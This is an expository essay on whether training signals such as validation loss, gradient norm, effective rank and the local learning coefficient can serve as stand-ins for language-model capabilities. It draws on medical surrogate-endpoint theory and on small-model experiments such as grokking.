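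An engineer can test the condition by training models with several recipes, measuring both the loss and the capability, and checking whether the recipe still helps predict the capability once the loss is known. In the example, a regression would give recipe B a coefficient of −7. However, a test that finds no effect of the recipe may be too weak to detect one. With one model from each recipe and 200 separate questions for each model, a standard significance test would miss a real gap of 7 points about 70% of the time. Medical researchers have the same difficulty. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* reports that validating Prentice's criterion in a single trial was hard, mainly for lack of statistical power.

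### The surrogate paradox and the criticism of Prentice's criterion

A surrogate fails worst when it points in the wrong direction. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. In the best-known case, regulators approved drugs for irregular heartbeat because they reduced the irregular beats, but later trials found that they increased the risk of cardiovascular death. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, write that the mistake had caused thousands of deaths by then.

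Average validation loss can improve while a capability gets worse. Suppose the validation text is half legal documents and half computer code, and programming accuracy drops by 20 points for each unit increase in code loss. In any one run both losses fall together, so the average loss tracks programming ability well. Now suppose a new recipe with more legal text ends with a legal loss 0.6 lower and a code loss 0.2 higher than the old recipe. The average loss improves by 0.2, but programming accuracy drops by 4 points.

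A simple condition, weaker than screening off, is enough to rule out the paradox. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) describes this condition, which is due to Wu and others. Applied to training, the condition is that accuracy rises as the loss falls under at least one of the two recipes, and that the new recipe is at least as accurate as the old one at every value of the loss. If accuracy rises as the loss falls under the old recipe, moving along its curve to the new recipe's lower loss can't reduce accuracy, and neither can switching to the new recipe at that loss. If accuracy rises this way only under the new recipe, the same argument works with the steps in the other order. In the example with recipes A and B, switching from A to B violates the condition because B is 7 points worse at every loss. Switching from B to A satisfies it, so if A had the lower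 loss, choosing A would not reduce accuracy.

This guarantee concerns averages. Ma and colleagues construct an example in which Prentice's criterion holds exactly. Patients with a good surrogate value succeed 75% of the time and those with a bad value 50%, whichever treatment they had. The treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never hurts anyone, and the average success rate rises by 3 points, but the treatment still harms 23.5% of the patients. The treatment also affects patients in ways that bypass the surrogate, and these effects cancel out on average. If test questions take the place of patients, a recipe could raise a model's average score slightly while the model loses the ability to answer almost a quarter of the questions. Screening off for a broad capability therefore guarantees nothing about the narrow skills within it.

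Prentice's criterion can also mislead about cause and effect, because it compares patients who have the same surrogate value after different treatments, and these may be different kinds of patients. Suppose runs with recipe A usually end at a loss of 2.0 and runs with recipe B usually end at 1.9. At a loss of 2.0, the A runs are typical and the B runs had an unlucky random start. If an unlucky start also hurts accuracy in ways that the loss doesn't reflect, B will look worse than A at equal loss even if the recipe itself doesn't hurt accuracy in those ways. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the general point that Prentice's model leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome.

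The statisticians Frangakis and Rubin proposed principal surrogacy in 2002. They group patients by the pair of surrogate values each would have with and without the treatment. This pair doesn't depend on whether a patient actually gets the treatment, so comparisons within a group are fair. A good surrogate satisfies causal necessity, which means that in groups where the treatment wouldn't change the surrogate, it doesn't change the outcome either.

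Principal surrogacy is hard to check in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. It is easier to check in training runs. An engineer can start two runs from the same random seed, use a different recipe in each, keep the pairs that end at nearly the same loss, and see whether their accuracy also agrees. The comparison is less clean when the recipes differ in architecture, because the same seed no longer gives the same starting point. A recipe can also pass this check and still make some skills worse. In a second example from Ma and colleagues, principal surrogacy holds but the treatment still harms 23.5% of patients.

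Many statisticians now prefer to evaluate a surrogate across many trials at once. Stijven and Gilbert (2026) call this the gold standard in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*. Each trial contributes one data point, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, and the surrogate is good if the first effect predicts the second across trials. For training, each data point would be the differences in loss and capability between two recipes. The two-recipe example shows why this differs from an ordinary correlation. Loss and accuracy are perfectly correlated within each recipe, but going from one recipe to the other improves the loss by 0.1 and lowers accuracy by 5 points.

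Stijven and Gilbert, who used data from COVID-19 vaccine trials of 2020 and 2021, also warn that a surrogate that works there may not be justified for vaccines with a different mechanism or for new variants of the virus. Similarly, a training signal validated on earlier training recipes may not be justified as a stand-in for capability after a developer changes the optimizer or the architecture.

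Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates because his criterion requires the relationship between surrogate and outcome to be exactly the same under every treatment. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls his criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". I don't expect a training signal to meet them exactly. An engineer can still use the criterion to ask how much the training recipe affects capability beyond what the signal captures, and whether that effect is small compared with the differences that matter.

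### Invariance

A network can compute the same function with two different parameter settings. Its capability is the same in either case, so a signal meant to measure capability should have the same value for both settings.

The model *f*(*x*) = *abx* has two parameters, and the settings (*a*, *b*) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give *f*(*x*) = *x*. If the training example is *x* = 1 with a target of 2, and the loss is half the squared error, both models output 1 and have a loss of 0.5. The gradient is (−*b*, −*a*), which has norm √2 ≈ 1.4 for the first setting and about 10 for the second. The gradient norms differ by a factor of about seven although the models behave identically, so an alarm set to go off at a norm of 5 would go off only for the second.

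The setting (2.78, 0.54) gives *f*(*x*) ≈ 1.5*x*, which is closer to the target than (1, 1), but both settings have a gradient norm of about 1.4. A difference in scale can therefore also hide a real difference between models. If two recipes start their weights at different scales, the gradient norm will probably also fail to screen off the recipe.

Plummer's preprint *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (2026) gives the statistical version of this condition. He calls a quantity identifiable if it has the same value for all parameter settings that produce the same distribution of data. If a hypothesis concerns a quantity that isn't identifiable, a setting that satisfies the hypothesis and one that violates it can produce identical data. In the worst case, the probabilities of the two kinds of error then add up to at least one, which is no better than tossing a coin,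 however much data is collected. Plummer considers tests on a model's outputs, whereas an engineer can read the gradient norm directly from the parameters. But the same reasoning shows that a statement about the gradient norm alone is not a statement about what the model can do.

The loss depends only on the model's outputs, so rescaling the weights without changing those outputs leaves it unchanged. The same rescaling can change the gradient norm and the curvature. The gradient noise scale is a partial exception. In the two-parameter model, rescaling multiplies the scatter of the gradients and their squared average by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In a network with many layers, rescaling changes how much each layer contributes to the two sums, so the factors usually don't cancel completely. RankMe doesn't change if all activations grow by the same factor, but it can change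 if only some do. For example, suppose two neurons have activations in separate directions, with singular values of 3 and 1. Tripling the second neuron's activations and dividing its outgoing weights by three raises RankMe from about 1.75 to 2, although the network still computes the same function if the neurons are linear or use the common ReLU activation.

A signal that isn't invariant can still help predict the next steps of training. With a learning rate of 0.001, one plain gradient step lowers the loss by about 0.002 for the setting (1, 1) and by about 0.1 for (10, 0.1). The gradient norm correctly predicts that the second model will improve faster, but it is misleading as a comparison of what the two models can do now.

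### A stable, monotone link function

The link function *g*, such as 90 − 20 × loss, converts a value of the signal into an estimate of the capability. It has to be monotone, either only rising or only falling over the range in use. Suppose the effective rank of a model's activations rises early in training and falls later, and the model's accuracy is 10% when the rank passes 40 on the way up and 70% on the way down. A rank of 40 then can't distinguish a weak model from a strong one. Adding the direction of change to the signal would fix this, and Prentice's use of the surrogate's whole history allows it.

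Even a perfect link function multiplies errors. If the signal is off by a small amount δ, the estimate of the capability is off by roughly δ times the slope of the curve:

$$\text{error in } C \;\approx\; |g'(s)|\,\delta$$

With a slope of 20 points per unit of loss, an error of 0.02 in the loss shifts the estimate by only 0.4 points. For exact match on ten-token answers, the success rate is e^(−10 × loss), a curve that is much steeper in places. At a loss of 0.36 per token, an error of 0.02 moves the success rate from 2.8% to somewhere between 2.3% and 3.4%. At a loss of 0.05, the same error moves it from 60% to between 49% and 73%. An engineer would need to know the loss very accurately to estimate the success rate where it is improving fastest.

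The total error also includes the scatter of models around the curve. If the noise in the signal contributes 1 point and the scatter 3 points, and the two are independent, the combined error is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2 points. Some of the apparent scatter will be sampling error in the benchmark scores used to fit the curve.

A link function is reliable only in the range where someone has checked it. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. The link function accuracy = 90 − 20 × loss would give it an accuracy of −126%.

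The hardest requirement is stability, meaning that the curve stays the same in a new run. Hsiao and Parast call the usual assumption that the curve carries over from completed medical studies to a new one "likely unrealistic", because the treatment may be given differently or the study population may differ. Their method instead uses the completed studies to estimate how much the curve varies between studies. It then draws many plausible curves for the new study and counts how often the treatment would be harmful, given the measured surrogate.

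Suppose past training recipes had curves with the same slope of 20 points per unit of loss, but a new recipe's curve is shifted up or down from the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A new recipe that lowers the loss by 0.1 has an expected gain of 2 points and, if the shifts follow a normal distribution, a 34% chance of being worse than the baseline. If it lowers the loss by 0.5, the expected gain is 10 points and the chance of being worse is about 2%. An imperfect signal can therefore support confident decisions about large improvements but not small ones, and most choices in a mature training programme involve small improvements.

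### Lead

Lead is the number of training steps between a signal's alarm and the appearance of the capability. The medical definition of a surrogate doesn't require lead, and Prentice even mentions that a later event could replace an earlier one that is hard to measure. But someone who monitors a run for dangerous abilities needs time to respond. In a run that makes one update per second, a lead of 1,000 steps is about 17 minutes. If a safety team takes two hours to review an alarm, the model will have the ability long before the review ends, unless the run pauses automatically.

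How far a training signal leads a capability depends on how the researcher dates the capability. Suppose accuracy reaches 10% at step 8,500 and 50% at step 10,000, and the signal appears at step 9,000. The signal is 1,000 steps early if the capability is dated at 50% accuracy, but 500 steps late if it is dated at 10%. Researchers should choose the threshold before they look at the signal. The lead should also be similar from run to run. If the signal comes 200 steps ahead in one run and 6,000 in another, it may still be a useful warning, but researchers can't use it to date the capability.

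### Few false alarms

An alarm that goes off at step 1 of every run is useless for predicting a capability, even though it always comes before the capability and usually by a long way, because it would go off in the same way if the capability never appeared. A less obvious example is an alarm that goes off when the loss drops below 3. The loss falls in nearly every run, so this alarm will precede any ability that arrives later in training. Researchers can detect the problem only by including runs in which the capability never appears, for example because the training data lack the necessary examples.

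The false alarm rate matters most when the capability is rare. Suppose 10 runs in 100 develop the capability, and an alarm goes off in all 10 and in 18 of the other 90. The false alarm rate is 20%, but only 10 of the 28 alarms, or 36%, are correct.

Checking a signal more often raises the chance of a false alarm during a run. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a run with 1,000 checks has a 63% chance of at least one. Neighbouring checks are correlated, so the true chance is lower, but researchers should still report false alarms per run rather than per check. They also need a fair number of comparison runs without the capability, because a signal that gives no false alarms in five such runs could still have a false alarm rate of up to 45% per run (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

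### Survival when someone optimizes the signal

A signal that tracks a capability well may stop doing so once an engineer or the training program tries to improve the signal itself. In the two-parameter model, for example, an engineer who wants a smaller gradient norm could move the parameters from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1), which cuts the norm sevenfold without changing the model's outputs. This rescaling doesn't change validation loss either, but a team could lower that loss by adding the validation text to the training data. The model would then memorize the text without becoming more capable elsewhere.

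A training signal can track a capability only because both have a common cause, in which case raising the signal directly might not improve the capability. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a treatment that affects both the surrogate and survival, but through completely independent routes. Similarly, longer training might raise a model's effective rank and also improve its arithmetic, with neither change causing the other. The rank would then be a good indicator of arithmetic ability in ordinary runs, but if an engineer added a loss term that raises the rank, arithmetic might not improve. Only an experiment that changes the signal can establish how the capability responds.

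Selecting models by a training signal is a mild form of optimization, even though it doesn't change any model. When an engineer trains 50 recipes and keeps the one with the lowest loss, the choice favours recipes whose loss makes them look better than they are. This effect grows with the number of candidates, so the engineer should test the best few on the capability directly.

### Which conditions each use needs

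The requirements for a training signal depend on whether it helps an engineer compare recipes, shows a safety team when an ability appears, or lets a controller adjust the learning rate.

| Condition | Ranking recipes | Timing an event | Steering a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | when the engineer chooses | at every check | at every adjustment |
| Screening off | across the recipes compared | between earlier runs and the monitored one | across all settings the controller may choose |
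| Invariance | if recipes scale weights differently | if the threshold comes from other runs | if the controller can change the scale of the weights |
| Link function | same direction everywhere; exact shape unnecessary | a stable threshold | direction and rough slope |
| Lead | unnecessary | longer than the response takes | only to prevent an event |
| Few false alarms | unnecessary | essential | if an alarm triggers a costly change |
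| Survival under optimization | if there are many candidates | if developers train against the alarm | essential |

Ranking models by a training signal is the least demanding use in one respect, because the engineer needs only their order, not the curve relating signal to capability. But ranking models from different recipes requires the signal to screen off the recipe, meaning that once the signal is known, the recipe gives no further information about capability. A high correlation within one run is not evidence of this. When recipes have large effects on capability that bypass the signal, the engineer can still use the signal to rank checkpoints of the same recipe.

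To predict when an ability will appear, a team has to set the alarm threshold using other runs, because fitting it to the monitored run would mean waiting until the ability had appeared, when the alarm is no longer useful. Those other runs are often much smaller, so the team is relying on screening off across model sizes as well as on the lead and the false alarm rate.

Using a signal to control training changes the run that the signal depends on. For example, a controller that lowers the learning rate whenever the gradient becomes noisy also changes the noise. The relationship between signal and capability therefore has to hold in the states the controller creates, including ones that never occurred in the runs used to validate the signal. Engineers can't test this with recordings of past runs, so they have to use the controller on some runs but not others and compare the resulting capabilities.

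## What theory derives about loss, gradients and capability

We can work out some of these conditions mathematically before training a model. The loss is the easiest signal to start with because it has an exact interpretation.

### Loss as fit to the text

Suppose that after a certain context real text continues with "the" 80% of the time and with "a" 20%, and that a model gives these words probabilities of 60% and 40%. Its expected loss at that point is −0.8 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.592. A model with the true probabilities would still have a loss of 0.500, because the next word is partly unpredictable. The other 0.092 is the cost of the model's wrong probabilities. The same split holds for any text:

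$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\ln p_\theta] \;=\; H(q) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_\theta)$$

Here *q* is the true distribution of the text and *p*_θ is the model's. The entropy *H*(*q*) is the loss of a perfect model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Since the entropy does not depend on the weights, minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the divergence. *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (Munn and Wei, 2025) switches between the two objectives for this reason.

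When we evaluate two models on the same validation text, the entropy cancels, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their divergences. Entropy can differ between texts, so a model with a loss of 1.2 on code and 2.0 on novels may be equally close to the true distribution on both. Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so we can't tell from a loss of 2.0 how much a model has left to learn.

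The divergence is an average over all tokens, so a rare ability hardly affects it. Suppose an ability matters for 0.1% of tokens, and training raises the model's probability of the correct token there from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but the average loss falls by only 0.0022. If token losses are independent and have a standard deviation of 3, the average over a batch of two million tokens has a standard error of about 0.002, which is about as large as the drop in loss from the ability.

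A very low loss limits how badly a model can predict the tokens that depend on a rare ability. The model's divergence from the true distribution is never negative in any context, so if the average loss is ε above the entropy, the average excess loss on a fraction *f* of the tokens is at most ε/*f*. Guaranteeing an excess below 0.1 on 0.1% of the tokens requires an average loss within 0.0001 of the entropy. If the average loss is 0.05 above the entropy, the bound on those tokens is 50, which is too high to rule anything out.

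In practice, a model's average loss depends mostly on the tokens it predicts badly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) computed the per-token loss of the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average came from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7.

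Validation loss is available and invariant, but the decomposition does not establish screening off for any capability narrower than predicting the text as a whole. Even a perfect fit does not guarantee skill. If a tenth of the sums in the text are wrong, a model with zero divergence that samples its answers will also get a tenth of its sums wrong.

### How one update changes a capability

A capability has a gradient if it is measured on a smooth scale, such as the log-probability of the right answers. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the change in the capability is approximately

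$$\Delta C \approx -\eta\,\nabla C\cdot\nabla L$$

Shu and Wei (2026) use this identity in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* to explain why models improve unevenly. With the loss gradient of (3, 4) and the learning rate of 0.01 used earlier, the step moves the parameters by (−0.03, −0.04) and lowers the loss by about 0.25. The capability gradients in the table all have the same length, so the step's effect on each capability depends on the direction of that capability's gradient.

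| Gradient of the capability | Change under the plain step | Change under the rescaled step |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, −4) | +0.25 | +0.07 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | −0.01 |
| (3, 4) | −0.25 | −0.07 |

In every row, the loss gradient has a norm of 5 and the loss falls by the same amount. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the gradient norm, however precisely measured, whether a given ability is growing.

The last column shows a step like Adam's. Suppose Adam's running averages of the squared gradient entries are 9 and 16. Dividing the gradient entries by the square roots of these averages, and again ignoring Adam's other running average, gives a step of (−0.01, −0.01). The loss falls by 0.07, and the capability in the middle row, which the plain step did not change, declines slightly. For such a step, the identity needs the preconditioner *M* from the update equation between its two gradients. Multiplying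 the capability's gradient by the actual change in the parameters is simpler and works for any optimizer. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) uses this form to attribute changes in loss to particular directions of movement.

The identity leaves out curvature. For the plain step, Shu and Wei bound the error by ½*S*η²‖∇*L*‖², where *S* limits how fast the capability's gradient can change. With *S* = 10, the error is at most 0.0125. That is small compared with a change of 0.25, but it could be the entire change for the capability whose predicted change is zero. The errors can also add up over thousands of steps.

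The same calculation explains why a narrow training objective can do little to improve an ability. Suppose a step on only the rare tokens from the earlier example would raise the ability by 0.25. If those tokens make up 0.1% of the loss and the rest of the text has no effect on the ability, an ordinary step raises it by 0.00025. Other text can speed up the improvement, because training that improves one capability also improves any capability whose gradient points in a similar direction.

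Shu and Wei also prove that concentrated updates make capabilities uneven, but they assume that no step lowers any capability under study. This excludes the last row of the table, which is the case a developer would most want to detect. Their preprint contains no experiments, and they acknowledge that they could have chosen a different list of capabilities.

For a single step, the identity gives the direction and slope that a controller needs. But it requires the capability's gradient, which an engineer can compute only from examples of the task. It also does not give the capability's current level, and it predicts changes only one step ahead.

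### Many sudden abilities under one smooth loss curve

Michaud and colleagues proposed a model in which a network learns separate skills, which they call quanta, and each is either present or absent. Some skills are useful more often than others, training acquires the most useful ones first, and the *k*-th skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to *k*^−(α+1). Suppose every skill lowers the loss from *b* to *a* on the tokens that need it. After *n* skills, the average loss is then approximately

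$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which makes the shares add up to one. The excess loss is a smooth power of the number of skills, although each skill arrives all at once.

With α = 1, the *k*-th skill affects 0.61/*k*² of the tokens, so the 25th affects about 0.1%, like the rare ability above. If learning a skill lowers the loss by 2.2 on the tokens it affects, fully learning the 25th lowers the average excess loss from 0.0546 to 0.0524, which bends the loss curve too little to notice.

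Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some of which appear far more often than others. Each subtask asks whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd number of ones. A small network learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order from most to least frequent, while the average loss followed a power law. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) repeated the experiment with 64 subtasks and found that the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop in a typical subtask's loss.

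If the model were exactly right, an engineer could convert the loss into the number of skills learned and, because skills are learned in a fixed order, tell which skills the network has. The link function for each skill would be a step at a known loss. But the engineer would have to know the final loss *a* and measure the current loss very precisely, to about one millionth to locate the 1,000th skill in the example.

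The assumption that models learn skills in a fixed order is also weak. Minniti and colleagues derive the order from the first-order identity. All the examples that need the same missing skill push the parameters in a similar direction, so the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, which depends on what the network already knows, divided by the share of examples that need it. They ran experiments with paired tasks, where the answer to a child task builds on the answer to its parent. The network learned the parents first when child questions were 1.1 times as common as parent questions. When child questions were five times as common, it learned most of the children first, apparently by learning them directly. A change in the data mixture can therefore change which skills a model has at a given loss, in which case predicting its capability requires knowing the training recipe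 as well as the loss.

Real language models fit this theory only loosely. Michaud and colleagues found that the Pythia models' losses on individual tokens did not split into learned and unlearned groups, and that most tokens improved at several model sizes. They suggest that such tokens depend on many skills. But smooth improvement is poor evidence for this. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) notes that even a token that depends on a single skill can improve smoothly if the network learns many subtasks in parallel.

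Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for the hidden jumps by splitting the loss on each example along directions in parameter space. In a small model trained to add three-digit numbers, grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but only the split curves also showed when the model learned to carry. As it stands, the method does not satisfy availability because it can be applied only to a finished run. It dates a jump by the sharpest acceleration in the whole curve, and it discards directions that did not lower the loss by the end of the run.

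### Training speed and the marginal likelihood

Instead of the current loss, one can use the area under the whole loss curve. Bayesian statistics provides a reason to do so. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings, and updates it after each data point. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model drawn from the prior would generate the whole dataset, and Bayesians use it to compare models. By the chain rule of probability,

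$$-\ln P(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln P(D_i \mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1})$$

Each term on the right is the learner's loss on a data point just before learning from it. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) concluded that models that need less data to predict well have a higher marginal likelihood, and that the sum of the training losses might be used to estimate this likelihood.

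Turning this into a theorem about gradient descent takes strong assumptions. The learner in the formula averages its predictions over all plausible parameter settings, but a training run has only one setting at a time. If each setting is drawn at random from the learner's updated distribution, the summed log-probabilities give a lower bound on ln *P*(*D*), and the gap is the total amount by which the data points shift that distribution. Applying this bound to a training run requires the run to produce such draws. Lyle and colleagues prove the bound for linear models initialized at random from the prior and trained to convergence on the data seen so far, and they extend it to infinitely wide networks under a modified training procedure. For ordinary networks they offer a conjecture, supported by experiments with small networks on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, where a lower sum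 of training losses went with a lower test loss.

Even the exact formula does not rank models by their final ability. Suppose model A assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the correct answers to three successive questions, and model B assigns 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. The losses sum to 1.02 for A and 1.77 for B, so A has the higher marginal likelihood, but B is the better predictor from the second question on. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) makes the general objection that the marginal likelihood measures how well the prior explains the data, and reports cases where it was negatively correlated with accuracy on new data. The paper recommends conditioning on an initial part of the data, which amounts to dropping the early terms. Without the first question, the sums are 0.33 for A and 0.16 for B, and the ranking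 reverses. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes the debate as unsettled, partly because a high marginal likelihood comes with some guarantees about performance on new data.

The sum of losses is available during training, and in a run that reads its text only once, each loss comes from a batch the model has not yet trained on. But the sum depends on the run's whole history, so two runs that reach identical weights, and therefore have the same capabilities, can have different sums if one started badly. At most, the sum can help rank training recipes on the data as a whole. Like the loss itself, it does not reveal rare abilities.

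### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, approximates the marginal likelihood by the shape of the loss around a solution. The negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood is the free energy. For *n* data points and the parameter settings near a minimum *w*\* of the loss,

$$F_n \approx n\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n$$

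where *L*ₙ is the loss on those data points. The number λ measures how complex the solution is. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

For the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂², the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, the loss stays low along both axes, so the area shrinks only like ε^(1/4) and λ = ¼. An ordinary statistical model with *d* parameters, all uniquely determined by the data, has λ = *d*/2. Neural networks have a lower λ because their parameters can move in many directions without changing the outputs.

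The formula penalizes complexity. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 lower than another and a λ higher by 72. At a million data points, the lower loss gives it an advantage of 1,000, and the higher λ adds a penalty of 72 × 13.8, also about 1,000. A Bayesian learner favours the simpler solution when it has less data than this and switches to the better-fitting one when it has more. Such a switch could look like an ability appearing suddenly. But *n* counts data points, not training steps, and the formula doesn't guarantee that gradient descent switches at the same point.

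Computing λ from its definition is infeasible for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it from the loss at nearby settings:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss of the samples} - L_n(w^*)\big),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\ln n}$$

The sampler starts at the checkpoint. Each step moves the parameters down the gradient of a batch, pulls them back towards the checkpoint with a strength γ, and adds random noise. After an initial period, the sampler averages the loss over the parameter values it visits. If a million data points give a loss of 2.00 at the checkpoint and 2.05 on average nearby, the estimate is 72,382 × 0.05, or about 3,600. One sampling step takes about as much computation as one training step. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses the same formula for transformers, where the researcher has to choose *n*, β and γ.

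A one-parameter loss ½μ*w*² shows what the estimator counts. The samples follow a bell curve whose variance is 1/(*n*βμ + γ), so the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}$$

When the pull is weak, the estimate is ½ for any curvature μ, which is correct. The pull lowers the estimate noticeably when its strength γ is comparable with *n*βμ. For example, the estimate is 0.45 when *n*βμ is nine times γ. If the network is then rescaled so that this weight becomes ten times larger and its curvature a hundred times smaller, with the outputs unchanged, the true λ stays at ½ but the estimate drops to 0.04.

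Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of variables, including this rescaling, leaves the true λ unchanged. A stand-in for capability must also have the same value for any two models that behave identically, and λ can differ between such models. For example, if the correct output is always zero, the model *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*w*₂²*x* has a loss proportional to *w*₁²*w*₂⁴. The settings (*w*₁, *w*₂) = (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give the output zero for every input, but λ is ½ at (0, 1), where the loss rises like *w*₁², and ¼ at (1, 0), where it rises like *w*₂⁴. In Plummer's terms, λ is not identifiable.

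The theory also assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes when applying the estimator to reinforcement learning. A checkpoint from the middle of a run usually isn't. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring how far the outputs of nearby parameter settings diverge from the checkpoint's outputs. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint, so the checkpoint is always at its minimum.

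Another difficulty is that the estimator's accuracy is hard to check on language models, because nobody knows their true coefficients. The coefficients are known for deep linear networks, and *From Global to Local* (2025) found that samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter did best there. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that the standard sampler moved the weights of a billion-parameter Pythia model by several times their size and changed its predictions. When the sampler was pulled back toward the original weights strongly enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected little but the pull.

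No formula converts λ into a capability, and even the sign of the relationship is uncertain. Lau and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with larger learning rates had a lower λ and higher test accuracy. Ji and colleagues, however, expect the parts of a network that do more of a computation to be more tightly constrained, which would raise their λ. Researchers therefore rely on experiments with small models to learn how λ changes as abilities appear.

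### Choosing a checkpoint by free energy

Munn and Wei apply free energy to a narrower problem, choosing the pretraining checkpoint that will adapt best to a later task. Their ideal criterion is the free energy of the checkpoint on the new task's data. It is low if many settings near the checkpoint perform well on that task. The developer usually doesn't have those data during pretraining, so Munn and Wei prove a bound that uses the pretraining data instead. With *m* examples of the new task,

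$$K^1+\lambda^1\,\frac{\ln m}{m}\;\le\; M K^0+D+\lambda^0\,\frac{\ln m}{m}$$

*K*⁰ is the checkpoint's divergence from the truth on the pretraining data, and *K*¹ is the lowest divergence on the new task among nearby settings. λ⁰ and λ¹ are the corresponding coefficients, and *D* does not depend on the checkpoint. *M* is the largest factor by which any example is more common in the new task than in pretraining. The proof assumes that *M* is finite, which is false if pretraining covers only horses and the new task only cars. It also assumes that λ¹ is no larger than λ⁰.

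The rule selects the checkpoint with the smallest right-hand side, which can be one with a higher loss. Suppose checkpoint A has a loss 0.01 lower than checkpoint B but a coefficient 100 higher, and *M* is 10. The rule selects B if *m*/ln *m* is below 100/(10 × 0.01) = 1,000, which means the new task has fewer than about 9,100 examples. More examples, or a new task that differs more from the pretraining data, would favour A. Because the rule minimizes an upper bound on the free energy, the checkpoint it selects may not have the lowest free energy on the new task.

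Munn and Wei tested the idea on ResNet-18, an image classifier, which they pretrained on 64 classes of images and then fine-tuned for 100 steps on 20 new classes. The pretraining loss often collapsed to similar values across runs, but the estimated free energy still distinguished them. The free energy's correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning was −0.82, and −0.89 when the model received only five examples of each of five classes. The best competing measure, geometric complexity, had correlations of −0.77 and −0.44.

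This is the only one of these results that addresses how a checkpoint will respond to further training, which can differ between checkpoints with equal benchmark scores. Its guarantee covers a Bayesian form of adaptation, not ordinary fine-tuning. Munn and Wei concede that rescaling the weights changes the free energy, although they expect normalization layers and weight decay to limit this in common networks. They also concede that estimating free energy for models with tens of billions of parameters remains a challenge. The main runs varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum, so the correlations support screening off across those settings but not across different pretraining data.

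## Experiments on small models whose abilities are known

The theory does not establish whether a signal changes before an ability appears, at the same time or afterwards. Researchers can observe the order if they build the task themselves, because a program can then check every answer and identify when the ability appeared to within a few checkpoints. Most of these experiments use transformers with fewer than 200 million parameters, and many of the papers are preprints by one or two people.

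### Grokking and hidden progress

In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks quickly learned to answer every training question but failed on new ones until much later, when they abruptly began to answer those too. Power and colleagues called this grokking. Yang (2026) repeated the experiment in *Feature Lottery?* with a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of all sums modulo 97. The network fitted its training examples by about step 250 and generalized at about step 8,900.

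Training loss can't be used to predict grokking because it is already close to zero before grokking begins. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, notes that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to grok or may never do so. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) adds that the delay before grokking can have different causes in runs with similar learning curves.

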